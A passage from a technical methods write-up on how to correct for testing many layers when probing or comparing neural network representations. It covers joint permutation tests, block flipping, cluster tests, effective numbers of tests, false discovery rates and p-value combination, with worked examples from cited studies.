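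The threshold adapts to the dependence between layers without the analyst having to estimate it. In the normal case with 32 layers, it corresponds to a single-layer p-value of about 0.0028 if every pair of layers has a correlation of 0.5, and about 0.013 if every pair has a correlation of 0.9. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.0016 in both cases. The earlier layer with $p = 0.004$ therefore fails Bonferroni but would pass the permutation threshold at a correlation of 0.9.

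*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) applies this method to truth probes. The paper pairs each true statement with a false one. In each of 200 permutations, it randomly swaps the labels within pairs, repeats the whole analysis at 29 layers, and records the highest AUC across layers on statements the probe wasn't trained on. No permutation reached the AUC from the real labels, so the p-value is $1/201 \approx 0.005$. The comparison is fair because the analysis of the real labels chose its best layer in the same way.

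The search can be much larger when researchers compare two models. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the idea that different neural networks are converging on a similar representation of the world. Studies of it often compute the similarity between every layer of one model and every layer of another, then report the best pair. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs and two 80-layer models have 6,400, so deeper models have more chances of a high score.

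Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for this by shuffling which text or image in one model is paired with which in the other, using the same shuffle at every layer, and recomputing the maximum. They identify this as Westfall and Young's (1993) "maxT" procedure. Their calibration also removes a bias that makes wide models look more similar than narrow ones. After both corrections, the convergence found in earlier work with global measures such as CKA largely disappeared, but models still agreed on which examples are each other's nearest neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same shuffling scheme, which keeps examples matched across the layers of each model while breaking the match between models.

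The maximum result across layers can mislead when chance results vary more at some layers than at others. In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), the spread of the shuffled results grows with depth in some models and shrinks in another. It is widest at layers where a few directions account for most of the variance in activations. The paper shuffles separately at each layer, which is fine for giving each layer its own threshold but could not calibrate a maximum or a count across layers. Even with a joint shuffle, the largest raw result would usually come from the layers with the widest spread, and a real effect at a layer with less spread could be missed. Subtracting each layer's average over shuffles and dividing by its standard deviation puts the layers on the same scale. The analyst has to do this to both the real and shuffled results before taking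 the maximum.

### Refitting thousands of probes

A joint permutation test with 1,000 shuffles and 32 layers requires 32,000 new probes, or 160,000 with fivefold cross-validation. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, avoids nearly all of this work by using ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Let $X$ hold the training examples' activations at one layer, $X_{\text{test}}$ the held-out examples' activations, $y$ the training labels coded as $+1$ and $-1$, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The probe's scores on the held-out examples are

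$$\hat u = X_{\text{test}}(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y = \Pi y .$$

The matrix $\Pi$ depends on the activations but not on the labels, so an analyst can compute it once for each layer and training split. Multiplying it by a shuffled $y$ then gives exactly the scores of a probe refitted to the shuffled labels. In Braun's test with two sets of 1,000 examples and activations of 2,048 numbers, computing $\Pi$ took 6.5 seconds and running 2,000 permutations took another 2.4 seconds. Refitting the probe each time would have taken an estimated 1.9 hours. The shortcut requires a $\lambda$ that doesn't depend on the labels, and it doesn't work for logistic regression, because those scores are not linear in the labels.

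Braun wants to detect whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. Braun tests whether a probe can distinguish the suspect questions from a reference set that the model should not have seen. The test statistic is a weighted sum of the probe's balanced accuracy over layers. Braun fixes the weights in advance, so there is only one test and no need to correct for the number of layers. The weights add up to zero, so an accuracy advantage that is the same at every layer cancels out.

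Refitting the probe matters because part of its success is due to chance in its training. In simulations with no real effect, Braun compared the permutation test with a bootstrap that resampled the examples but kept the probe fixed. At a nominal 5% level, the bootstrap gave false positives in 3.0 to 8.7% of cases, and the permutation test in 2.0 to 2.5%.

Anything else that the analyst estimates from the data can cause a similar problem. The suspect and reference questions may differ in wording, which a probe may detect better at some layers than at others. Braun estimates this effect by splitting the reference set into two differently worded groups, training probes to tell them apart, and subtracting the resulting layer profile. In a simulation where wording became easier to detect with depth, the subtraction reduced the false-alarm rate from 72% to 5%.

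The subtracted profile depends on a random split, but the permutation test held the profile fixed. Braun tested models that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions. One of four tests gave a p-value of 0.0075, in a model trained on the questions 7 times. However, neither test on a model trained on them 50 times was significant. Across eight random seeds for the split, the subtracted amount varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the statistic did across permutations. Including this variation raised the p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

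The safest approach is to repeat every label-dependent step within each permutation. In one of its tests, *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) chooses the penalty strength again and refits the classifier in each of 1,000 permutations.

### Which examples can exchange labels

A permutation test requires exchangeability, which means that under the null hypothesis, every rearrangement in the test is as likely as the observed one. Shuffling labels freely across examples is valid when the examples are independent, but if the examples form related groups, only some shuffles are valid.

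Suppose a data set has 100 questions with four paraphrases each, and all paraphrases of a question have the same label. Shuffling all 400 labels individually would give paraphrases of the same question different labels, which never happens in the real data. Each question's quirks would partly cancel across its paraphrases, so the shuffled results would vary too little and the test would produce too many false positives. The analyst should instead shuffle labels between questions, so that all four paraphrases of a question still share a label. If each group contains both labels, as when the groups are proteins and the labels apply to residues, shuffling within groups keeps each group's share of positive labels the same.

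*Same Evidence, Different Target* deals with a case between these two. It trains a classifier to read from a model's activations how a piece of evidence bears on a causal question. There are four labels, such as "favors" and "challenges", and several examples can share a scenario. For each scenario, the paper randomly permutes the four labels and applies the same permutation to all its examples. Two examples from the same scenario therefore share a label afterwards if and only if they did before.

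With more levels, such as paraphrases within questions and questions within topics, the analyst can shuffle whole topics, shuffle questions within a topic, or do both. Each shuffle may exchange only units that are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. There may also be very few possible arrangements. With six topics, three per label, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so no one-sided p-value can be below 0.05, however many prompts there are.

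### Flipping blocks of layers

A published paper may report only one result per layer and none for individual examples. Joint permutation is then impossible, but the reader can shuffle whole runs of neighbouring layers. Brain-imaging researchers do something similar with measurements over time. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) divides a series of brain scans into blocks of 10 consecutive time points and shuffles the blocks 5,000 times, keeping the order within each block.

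Shuffling the order of blocks makes sense when the series behaves about the same throughout, but layer profiles rarely do. To compare methods A and B, it is better to keep each block in place and flip the signs of all the A − B differences within it together. With 32 layers and blocks of 4, there are 8 blocks and $2^8 = 256$ combinations of signs, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/256, or about 0.004. With blocks of 8, the smallest is 1/16, or about 0.06, so the test can never reach significance at the 5% level.

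If A's eight losses in the example of 24 wins at 32 layers are layers 1 to 8, A wins six blocks of 4 layers and loses two. Flipping the blocks gives at least 24 wins in 37 of the 256 combinations, so the p-value is 0.14 instead of the 0.0035 from the binomial test. With blocks of 8, A wins three blocks out of four, and the p-value is 5/16, or 0.31.

This test also depends on exchangeability. If A and B are equally good, swapping their names flips the signs of all 32 differences and leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Flipping one block but not its neighbour is valid only if the blocks are independent. If dependence extends beyond a block, an unusual sample of examples can favour A in several blocks at once. Flipping the blocks separately rarely produces that pattern, so the test gives too many false positives.

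The table shows how serious this can be. The fourth column shows how much of the true variance of the average difference the flips reproduce, assuming the fading correlation used earlier (0.9 raised to the distance between layers). The last column gives the chance that A has a positive average in every block when the methods are equally good, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of layers. If the test were valid, the third and last columns would match.

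| Block length | Number of blocks | Smallest one-sided p-value | Share of variance reproduced | True chance that A wins every block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 2.3×10⁻¹⁰ | 7% | 0.03 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.004 | 26% | 0.25 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.06 | 46% | 0.36 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.25 | 72% | 0.45 |

Longer blocks bring the true false-positive rate closer to the nominal rate, but the test loses power to detect real effects. No block length corrects for a source of error shared by all layers, such as a test set that favours A throughout.

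An analyst who has estimated the correlations can choose a block length at which they are close to zero. Under the fading pattern, layers 20 apart still have a correlation of 0.12, so a 32-layer model is too short for two such blocks. Block flipping is therefore most useful as a check on published counts. A count that isn't significant even under block flipping, which is probably too lenient, provides little evidence. A significant result is harder to interpret without knowing how far the dependence extends. An analyst with results for individual examples should use joint permutation, which doesn't require a block length.

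### Similar layers in 24 models

Wolfram and Schein compared a test that treats every measurement as independent with one that keeps blocks of layers together. They wanted to know whether layers at corresponding depths of different models represent texts in similar ways. They ran 2,048 web texts through 24 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and found each text's ten nearest neighbours at every layer. The similarity between two layers is the average share of a text's neighbours that the layers have in common.

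For two models, the similarities form a table with one row for each layer of the first and one column for each layer of the second. If layers at corresponding depths are most alike, the highest values lie along the diagonal. Models often have different numbers of layers, so Wolfram and Schein define a wider diagonal band. For a table with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, where $n \ge m$, the band contains each cell $(i, j)$ with $j \le i \le j + n - m$. Their test statistic is the average similarity inside the band minus the average outside it.

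A t-test comparing the two groups of cells gave p-values of at most $8 \times 10^{-7}$ for every pair of models. But the table for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, has $42 \times 32 = 1{,}344$ cells computed from only 74 layers. All cells in a row share a layer of one model, and neighbouring rows come from layers that share most of their residual stream.

Wolfram and Schein therefore also used a block bootstrap. They drew $5 \times 5$ blocks of cells at random from the table, with replacement, to build a new table of the same size. The blocks could overlap and wrap around the edges, so every cell had the same chance of appearing. This preserves similarities between nearby cells but scrambles the diagonal. They made 100,000 such tables for each pair of models and used the share with a difference at least as large as the original table's as the p-value.

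| Test | Largest p-value over all pairs of models |
|---|---|
| t-test on separate cells | 0.0000008 |
| Bootstrap with $5 \times 5$ blocks | 0.00484 |
| Bootstrap with $10 \times 10$ blocks | 0.0154 |

The conclusion still holds with either block size, and all 276 pairs are significant at the 5% level. For most pairs, none of the 100,000 scrambled tables produced a difference as large as the real one. A claim about every pair, like a claim about every layer, needs no correction beyond reporting the largest p-value.

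Accounting for the dependence between nearby cells still raised the largest p-value by a factor of about 6,000, and doubling the block length then tripled it. The second increase may mean the dependence extends beyond five layers. But larger blocks also contain longer pieces of the diagonal, which makes the scrambled tables more like the real one. The smallest model has only 16 layers, so a $10 \times 10$ block covers more than half its depth. Neither block size fully preserves the dependence between distant cells in the same row.

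The bootstrap also keeps the 2,048 texts fixed, so its p-values don't measure how much the pattern would vary with other texts. When Wolfram and Schein repeated the comparison with other web text, such as film reviews, the diagonal was generally present. With random strings of letters and digits, models still shared many nearest neighbours, but the diagonal disappeared because early and late layers all grouped strings by their last few characters.

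Wolfram and Schein's method is a bootstrap because it draws blocks with replacement. A permutation test uses every piece of the data exactly once and is exact if the rearrangements are exchangeable, whereas a bootstrap is approximate. The earlier bootstrap for correlations between layers keeps the real effect in the data, so its resampled results centre on the observed effect. A test needs data in which the effect is absent, so Wolfram and Schein had to scramble the diagonal.

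### Runs of layers and where an effect lies

Brain researchers often look for effects that last for several neighbouring time points, and their cluster-based permutation test applies equally well to neighbouring layers. *Structure leads and dominates comprehension in naturalistic reading* (2025) uses the test on recordings of brain activity during reading. For each participant, the paper estimates how strongly a property of the text affects brain activity at each time point. It then computes a t-statistic over participants at each point and groups neighbouring points whose t-statistics exceed a threshold into clusters. The mass of a cluster is the sum of its t-statistics.

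The researchers randomly flip the sign of each participant's whole time course, recompute the clusters, and record the largest cluster mass. They repeat this 5,000 times to find out how large a cluster can get by chance. Flipping the whole time course keeps the dependence between neighbouring time points, and taking the largest mass accounts for the search over all clusters.

In a layer sweep, examples replace participants and each example's layer profile replaces a time course. An analyst comparing A and B would flip the signs of an example's differences at all layers together. A moderate advantage at ten neighbouring layers can then be significant even if no single layer passes the maximum test. The analyst has to fix the threshold for forming clusters in advance, because a low threshold favours weak effects across many layers and a high one favours strong effects across few.

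The p-value in a cluster test applies to the cluster's total mass, under the null hypothesis that there is no effect at any layer. A significant cluster from layer 12 to layer 19 is therefore evidence of an effect at some layer, but it does not show that the effect begins at layer 12 or is present at all eight layers. A layer joins the cluster if it passes a threshold that is usually too low for significance on its own. Noise at the edges can extend or shorten the cluster, by several layers if the noise is correlated. For a claim about layer 12 itself, the analyst should use the threshold from the maximum test or name the layer in advance.

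In simulations, Rahimimovassagh and colleagues used the five-block rule to locate the start of the weak signal exactly, at stage 20. But when they resampled the proteins, the 95% interval for the start ran from stage 0 to stage 22. Any claim that information "emerges at layer 12" needs a similar interval for the starting layer.

### What the null hypothesis leaves out

Shuffling labels tests the null hypothesis that the labels are unrelated to the activations. This hypothesis is often so implausible that we learn little by rejecting it. In Wolfram and Schein's data, if each layer's ten neighbours were picked at random, two layers would agree on about 0.5% of them. The probability of 40% agreement or more would then be on the order of $10^{-143{,}449}$. This rules out pure chance, but two layers can agree this much simply because both respond to some superficial feature of the texts.

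Even untrained networks can pass a shuffled-label test. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) compares how different networks arrange the same words, and shuffles the words in one network to measure chance agreement. It swaps only words of equal length, so that length alone cannot produce a significant result. The real agreement exceeded every shuffled value in all comparisons, including those with an untrained network. The paper therefore also marks which trained networks show more agreement than the untrained one by over twice the estimated standard error.

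*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) makes the same distinction for models trained on brain recordings. A probe for Alzheimer's disease scored 0.860, compared with an average of 0.507 on shuffled diagnoses (p = 0.0099). According to the paper, this test shows that the probe's score depends on the diagnoses, but showing that a pretrained network does better than a random one requires comparing the two directly.

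*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares trained networks with random ones to separate what a model has learned from what its inputs and architecture already provide. For its geography task, the paper kept Pythia-160M's trained word embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and gave all the transformer blocks random weights. A probe on the embeddings explained about 45% of the variance in places' coordinates, and a probe after the last random layer still explained about 38%. The residual stream carries the embeddings forward, so probes can succeed at every layer even when the layers have learned nothing.

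What researchers randomize determines what they test. Randomizing every weight tests whether training contributed anything, while randomizing all but the embeddings tests whether the layers contributed anything beyond them. The paper also suggests randomizing a single block or using a partly trained model. In steering experiments, researchers often compare the steering vector with random directions.

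The paper tests each layer separately against its 100 random copies, but an analyst could also use the same copies to test a count or maximum across layers. Each copy gives a result for every layer, so the analyst can compute the statistic once per copy and compare the trained model's value with those 100 values. Standardizing each layer's result by its average and spread over the copies would prevent layers with naturally high scores from dominating the statistic.

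A test that compares the trained model with copies given random weights keeps the residual connections, so it includes the dependence they create between layers. That dependence may not exactly match the trained model's. Effective depth in Llama-3.1-8B was lower with random weights than after training, which suggests that layers are even more alike in a random network. If so, the number of layers above a threshold would vary more between random copies than between trained models with no real effect, and the test would be somewhat too strict.

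The random copies all process the same examples, so their spread reflects variation in the weights but not in the choice of examples. An analyst can account for both by resampling the examples, using the same sample at every layer and in every network, and recomputing the trained model's advantage over the average random copy. If the advantage remains in nearly all resamples, it is unlikely to depend on a few unusual examples.

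## Estimating an effective number of tests

The maximum test corrects a search over layers by the right amount, but it requires results for individual examples and many refitted probes. Bonferroni requires only the p-values, but it overcorrects when layers are alike. An effective number of tests is a compromise. The analyst uses the correlations between layers to estimate how many independent tests the 32 layers are equivalent to, then divides 0.05 by that number instead of by 32.

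### From genetic markers to layers

The idea comes from genetics, where testing two neighbouring markers (positions in the DNA where people commonly differ) for association with a disease can be close to running one test twice. Cheverud proposed a correction in 2001, Nyholt adapted it in 2004, and Li and Ji (2005) and Galwey (2009) offered alternatives. *The poolr Package for Combining Independent and Dependent p Values* (Cinar and Viechtbauer, 2022) describes all of these methods and presents software to compute them.

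The formulas start from the matrix $R$ of correlations between the $L$ test statistics. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_L$ are the variances of $L$ uncorrelated combinations of the standardized statistics, and they always add up to $L$. Independent tests have eigenvalues that all equal 1. If the tests are identical, one eigenvalue is $L$ and the rest are 0. The estimates are

$$m_{\text{Nyholt}} = 1 + (L-1)\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\lambda)}{L}\right),$$

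$$m_{\text{Li–Ji}} = \sum_i f(\lambda_i), \qquad f(x) = I(x \ge 1) + x - \lfloor x \rfloor,$$

$$m_{\text{Galwey}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \sqrt{\lambda_i}\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i}.$$

In Li and Ji's formula, $I(x \ge 1)$ is 1 if $x$ is at least 1 and 0 otherwise, and $\lfloor x \rfloor$ is $x$ rounded down. An eigenvalue of at least 1 therefore counts as one test plus its fractional part, and a smaller eigenvalue counts as itself. All three formulas give $L$ for independent tests and 1 for identical tests, but they differ for partially correlated tests.

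### One matrix, several answers

Suppose every pair of 32 layers has a correlation of 0.9. The largest eigenvalue is $1 + 31 \times 0.9 = 28.9$, and the other thirty-one are 0.1. The sample variance of the eigenvalues is 25.92, which is 0.81 when divided by 32. The three estimates are then

$$m_{\text{Nyholt}} = 1 + 31 \times 0.19 \approx 6.9,$$

$$m_{\text{Li–Ji}} = 1.9 + 31 \times 0.1 = 5.0,$$

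$$m_{\text{Galwey}} = \frac{(5.38 + 31 \times 0.316)^2}{32} \approx 7.2.$$

Two other effective numbers are much smaller. The participation ratio, $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, is 1.2. Researchers often use it to count the main directions of variation in a data set. The effective number of layers for an average is $32/28.9 \approx 1.1$.

The table adds two other patterns of correlation. The row for the maximum test shows 0.05 divided by that test's threshold for a single layer, assuming one-sided tests and normal scores. The three formulas are meant to approximate this number.

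| Effective number | Every pair at 0.5 | Every pair at 0.9 | 0.9 to the power of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheverud–Nyholt | 24 | 6.9 | 25 |
| Li–Ji | 17 | 5.0 | 13 |
| Galwey | 21 | 7.2 | 13 |
| From the maximum test | 18 | 4 | 13 |
| Participation ratio | 3.7 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| Layers, for an average | 1.9 | 1.1 | 2.4 |

Li and Ji's estimate comes closest in all three cases. It is slightly too low when every pair has a correlation of 0.5, where a threshold of 0.05/17 gives at least one false positive in about 5.2% of studies.

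### Why searching and averaging differ

When every pair of layers has a correlation of 0.9, each layer's score is $0.95Z + 0.32E_\ell$, where $Z$ is again shared by all layers and $E_\ell$ is specific to layer $\ell$. Averaging over 32 layers nearly eliminates the $E_\ell$ terms but leaves the $Z$ term, so the average is barely more precise than one layer's score.

A search for the best layer picks the one with the largest $E_\ell$ instead of averaging out the separate parts. The largest of 32 draws is about 2.07 on average, so the search alone makes the best score about $0.32 \times 2.07 \approx 0.65$ standard errors higher than a typical layer's. The correction has to account for this increase, even though the layers together contain little more information than one layer.

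The formulas reflect the same difference. Galwey's takes square roots of the eigenvalues, which gives the many small ones more weight, while the participation ratio squares them, so the largest dominates. Nyholt's estimate and the participation ratio actually use the same input. If $q$ is the average squared correlation between different layers, then

$$m_{\text{Nyholt}} = 1 + (L-1)(1-q), \qquad \text{participation ratio} = \frac{L}{1+(L-1)q}.$$

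With $q = 0.81$, the first is 6.9 and the second is 1.2. Reporting "the effective number" without its purpose is therefore ambiguous.

Using an effective number of tests as the sample size of a sign test can still greatly overstate the evidence. Suppose method A beats method B at all 32 layers, and an analyst with an effective number of 7 treats this as 7 wins out of 7. The one-sided p-value is $1/128 \approx 0.008$. But if every pair of layers has a correlation of 0.9, A would win at all 32 layers by chance about 25% of the time. The count-variance formula gives an effective number of only 1.4 layers for the count of wins.

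### Deriving a threshold and checking it

An analyst with saved activations can estimate the matrix under the null hypothesis and derive a threshold as follows:

1. Shuffle the labels several hundred times, using the same shuffle at every layer, and save the 32 test statistics from each shuffle.
2. Correlate the statistics between layers to get $R$.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of $R$ and one of the estimates, $m$.
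4. Call a layer significant if its p-value is below $0.05/m$.
5. Find the largest standardized statistic in each shuffle, and check that only about 5% of these maxima pass the threshold.

In the uniform case with a correlation of 0.9, Galwey's estimate is about seven effective tests, which gives a threshold of $0.05/7 \approx 0.007$. The chance of any false positive is then about 3%, compared with 0.8% for Bonferroni. A layer with $p = 0.004$ has an adjusted p-value of 0.13 under Bonferroni, 0.03 with seven effective tests, and 0.02 in the maximum test.

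The fifth step makes the third and fourth unnecessary, since an analyst who has the shuffles can take the threshold directly from the maxima. The effective number is more useful to a reader who has only the published p-values and an estimate of $R$. Even then, a simulation is usually better. Cinar and Viechtbauer's software can draw thousands of sets of normal test statistics with correlation matrix $R$, convert them to p-values, and record the smallest in each set. The adjusted p-value is the share of simulated sets whose smallest p-value is at or below the observed one, with 1 added to both counts as in a permutation test. With 32 layers this takes seconds. The simulation still assumes joint normality and a good estimate of $R$, but it calculates the adjusted p-value directly instead of using the eigenvalue formula.

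The matrix should contain correlations between the test statistics, not similarities between activations, so a table of CKA values is the wrong input. *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies* used correlations between test statistics and found that Li and Ji's estimate agreed well with simulations.

Cinar and Viechtbauer suggest converting the correlations between test statistics into correlations between p-values. A correlation of 0.9 becomes 0.89 for one-sided p-values but 0.70 for two-sided ones, because a two-sided p-value doesn't depend on the sign of the effect. In the 32-layer example, the two-sided conversion raises Li and Ji's estimate from 5 to 11 and Galwey's from 7.2 to 14.7. The two-sided maximum test corresponds to about 4.5 tests, so the conversion makes the correction far stricter than necessary here.

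### Where the formulas fail

Cinar and Viechtbauer call these corrections "ad hoc rather than principled" and cite earlier criticism by Dudbridge and Koeleman (2004) and Salyakina and colleagues (2005). They point out that most of the formulas can give the wrong answer even when the right one is obvious.

Suppose 32 layers form two independent blocks of 16, and all layers within a block give identical results, so there are only two distinct tests. Li and Ji's formula and Galwey's both give 2, but Nyholt's gives 17. If the blocks instead contain 30 layers and 2 layers, Galwey's estimate falls to 1.5, although there are still two distinct tests. Rounding it down to 1 would remove the correction, and the chance of a false positive would be $1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$.

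Other published formulas differ even more. Gao and colleagues count how many of the largest eigenvalues are needed to exceed 99.5% of the sum of all the eigenvalues, which gives 31 when every pair of 32 layers has a correlation of 0.9. Chen and Liu's formula, which uses the seventh power of each correlation, gives 2. An analyst who used 31 would barely correct for the similarity between layers, and one who used 2 would have a nearly 9% chance of a false positive.

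The choice of formula can also determine whether a result from real data is significant. Cinar and Viechtbauer analysed 23 markers in the gene *GRID2IP* for an association with depression scores. The Bonferroni-adjusted p-value was 0.068. It fell to 0.060 with Nyholt's estimate of 20 effective tests, 0.045 with Li and Ji's estimate of 15, and 0.039 with Galwey's estimate of 13. Simulating from the correlation matrix gave 0.052, which corresponds to about 17 or 18 tests. A researcher who tried several formulas and reported the most favourable would have made a nonsignificant result look significant.

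Their larger simulation used real genetic data from 102 people and 30,910 genes. For each gene, they assigned people to disease and control groups at random 1,000 times and recorded how often each method found an association. Bonferroni with Li and Ji's estimate had an average false-positive rate of about 5%, as intended, but the rate was well above that for some genes. A formula that works on average can therefore still fail for the one matrix available to an analyst with a single model.

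The effective number of tests also depends on the significance level. When every pair of layers has a correlation of 0.9, the one-sided maximum test corresponds to about 4 independent tests at the 5% level, 5 at the 1% level and 7 at the 0.1% level. The eigenvalue formulas give the same estimate at all three levels.

Estimating $R$ from too few shuffles makes the correction too weak. Even if 32 layers are independent, noise in their estimated correlations makes the eigenvalues unequal. With 100 shuffles, Galwey's formula would give about 29 instead of 32. With 20 shuffles, the matrix has at most 19 nonzero eigenvalues, so the estimate cannot exceed 19.

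Rounding matters most when the effective number of tests is small. Cinar and Viechtbauer (2026) state in their software manual, *Methods for Pooling P-Values from (Dependent) Tests*, that the software rounds fractional estimates down. Rounding down is cautious for a sample size, but it makes a multiple-comparison correction too lenient. For example, rounding 6.9 down to 6 raises the significance threshold by 15%. *Exome-wide association analysis reveals novel coding sequence variants associated with lipid traits* keeps the fraction, multiplying an effective number of 3.41 for four blood-lipid measurements by 54,463 for the genetic variants. Rounding 3.41 down to 3 would have raised its threshold by 14%.

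Li and Ji's formula always gives a whole number when none of the eigenvalues is negative, because they add up to $L$, and its result can change abruptly. If the correlation between every pair of 32 layers rises from 0.903 to 0.904, the largest eigenvalue passes 29 and the estimate drops from 5 to 4.

### False discoveries across layers

A researcher who wants to list all the layers with an effect may accept a few false positives to find more real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th smallest of the 32 p-values is at most $0.05k/32$, then declares the $k$ layers with the smallest p-values significant. If the tests are independent, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the declared layers, is at most 5%. The share counts as zero when the procedure declares no layers significant.

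Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2001 that this guarantee also holds under a form of positive dependence. One-sided tests with jointly normal statistics meet this condition if none of the correlations are negative, but two-sided tests may not. A stricter version of the procedure keeps the guarantee under any dependence, but it divides every threshold by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/32 \approx 4.1$.

The 5% false discovery rate is an average over many studies, and correlation can concentrate the errors in a few of them. If 32 identical layers have no effect, none will be significant in 95% of studies and all 32 will be in the other 5%. The false discovery rate is still 5%, but a long list of significant layers is no stronger evidence of real effects than a short one.

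*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) applies the procedure separately to the layers of each model. The study appended a correct or an incorrect one-token answer to each of 300 questions and compared how the models processed the two versions. With the correct answer, 60 to 65% of the attention from the answer token went to words marked as important for answering correctly, compared with 42 to 46% with the incorrect answer. The difference was significant at 15 to 39 layers per model, in models with 16 to 40 layers. These counts reasonably describe how widespread the effect is, but 39 significant layers do not amount to 39 replications, because all the layers use the same questions.

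The Mann–Whitney test that Marín uses at each layer treats the correct and incorrect versions as independent samples. Each question appears in both, so a paired test would suit the design better. Ignoring the pairing usually makes a test too conservative, so this probably doesn't explain the large number of significant layers.

Marín also tests the models' preference between the two answers at whichever layer shows the weakest preference for the correct one. The p-value should account for this search over layers, and multiplying it by the number of layers would be enough. The correction would hardly matter for the largest effects, since at that layer some models gave the incorrect answer about 11.5 times the probability of the correct one.

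Benjamini–Hochberg also needs enough shuffles when the p-values come from permutation tests. With 199 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.005, so the procedure can declare either none of the 32 layers significant or at least four. It would miss an effect at a single layer, however strong. With 999 shuffles, it can declare a single layer significant.

### Combining p-values from dependent layers

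Combining the p-values gives one test of the null hypothesis that no layer has an effect. Brown's method keeps the total from Fisher's method, $X^2 = -2\sum_\ell \ln p_\ell$, but corrects its variance for correlation. Under the null hypothesis, the total has mean $E = 2L$ and variance

$$V = 4L + \sum_{\ell \ne m} \mathrm{Cov}(-2\ln p_\ell, -2\ln p_m).$$

The analyst calculates the covariances from the correlations between the test statistics, assuming joint normality. Brown's method then divides $X^2$ by $c = V/(2E)$ and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with $f = 2E^2/V$ degrees of freedom.

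Suppose all 32 layers have a one-sided p-value of 0.2 and every pair of test statistics has a correlation of 0.9. The covariance for each pair is about 3.53, so $V \approx 3{,}630$, $c \approx 28.4$ and $f \approx 2.3$. Dividing the total of 103 by $c$ gives 3.6, and the combined p-value is about 0.20, compared with 0.0015 from Fisher's original method.

An effective number of tests does not correct Fisher's method nearly as well. The usual adjustment multiplies $X^2$ by $m/L$ and uses $2m$ degrees of freedom. With $m = 7$, this gives a p-value of 0.07 in this example. In the gene simulations, Cinar and Viechtbauer found that none of the four eigenvalue estimates brought the average false-positive rates of Fisher's or Stouffer's method close enough to 5%. Brown's method had an average rate of 5%, and its rate varied less between genes than that of any other method they tested.

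Brown's method requires the analyst to know whether the p-values are one-sided or two-sided, because the covariances differ. In a separate analysis, Cinar and Viechtbauer combined two-sided p-values for the *GRID2IP* markers and obtained a p-value of 0.00026. A software package that assumes one-sided tests gave about 0.00001.

The Cauchy combination test does not need a correlation matrix. It computes

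$$T = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\tan\big((0.5-p_\ell)\pi\big), \qquad p = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arctan T}{\pi}.$$

If all 32 p-values are 0.2, the combined p-value is also 0.2, as it should be for identical layers. If one layer has $p = 0.001$ and the others have $p = 0.5$, the combined p-value is 0.032, which matches Bonferroni's to three decimal places. The test is approximately valid under many kinds of dependence, and the approximation is best for small p-values. But p-values near 1 can cancel small ones. For example, if A strongly beats B at one layer and strongly loses at another, the one-sided p-values might be 0.001 and 0.999, which contribute equal and opposite amounts to $T$.

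For small p-values, the Cauchy test gives nearly the same result as their harmonic mean, $L/\sum_\ell(1/p_\ell)$. The harmonic mean p-value of Wilson (2019) also allows for positive dependence without requiring a correlation matrix. On the *GRID2IP* markers it gave 0.013, compared with 0.00026 from Brown's method. A method that uses the correlations can detect many moderate effects together, whereas the harmonic mean depends mainly on the smallest p-values.

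A small combined p-value shows only that at least one layer has an effect. Showing that most layers have an effect requires a different test, such as the one based on the 17th smallest p-value.

### Significance lost in conversation data

Schessl also measured how many significant results disappear when an analysis accounts for dependence between observations, which here are conversation turns rather than layers. The problem is similar because turns from the same conversation share its general character. Schessl tested 113 associations between text measurements and labels for manipulative behaviour across 11,639 pairs of turns.

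Schessl first treated every turn as independent and found 65 significant associations after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Schessl then combined the effective-sample-size formula for two autocorrelated series with a bootstrap that resampled whole conversations. Only 35 of the 65 associations remained significant at the 5% level, and applying Benjamini–Hochberg to the new p-values left 30.

The effective-sample-size formula does not account for all of this loss, because it corrects only for dependence between successive turns. The bootstrap also captured differences between conversations, so it determined which associations remained significant. One running total had a correlation of 0.186 with a label over 11,395 pairs of turns, which would be overwhelming evidence if the turns were independent. When Schessl resampled whole conversations, the p-value was 0.059. In a layer sweep, correcting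 only for the smoothness of a profile would similarly miss the uncertainty from the choice of examples.

Associations that remained significant after the correction also replicated more often in Schessl's main held-out set (28.6%) than those that were significant only when turns were counted as independent (9.5%). Schessl used a stricter version of the effective-sample-size formula to classify the associations for this comparison.

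The 46% loss is specific to these conversations, which came from four users, one of whom contributed 79% of the pairs of turns. On three public dialogue datasets, the same kind of correction removed 0%, 0% and 5.3% of the significant results.

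## Testing on held-out layers

"Held-out" can refer to two practices. A researcher can pick the best layer using some examples and test that layer on new examples, which gives a valid test without correcting for the search over layers. A researcher can also form a hypothesis at some layers and test it at the remaining layers, usually with the same examples. Holding out only layers in this way gives much weaker evidence than it seems to.

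### Choosing a layer on one set of examples

To hold out examples, a researcher does the following:

1. Divide the examples into training, validation and test sets, keeping related examples together.
2. Fit a probe at every layer on the training set.
3. Choose the layer with the best validation score, using a rule for ties fixed in advance.
4. If desired, refit the probe at that layer on the training and validation sets combined.
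5. Score that one layer on the test set, and compute the p-value or confidence interval over test examples.

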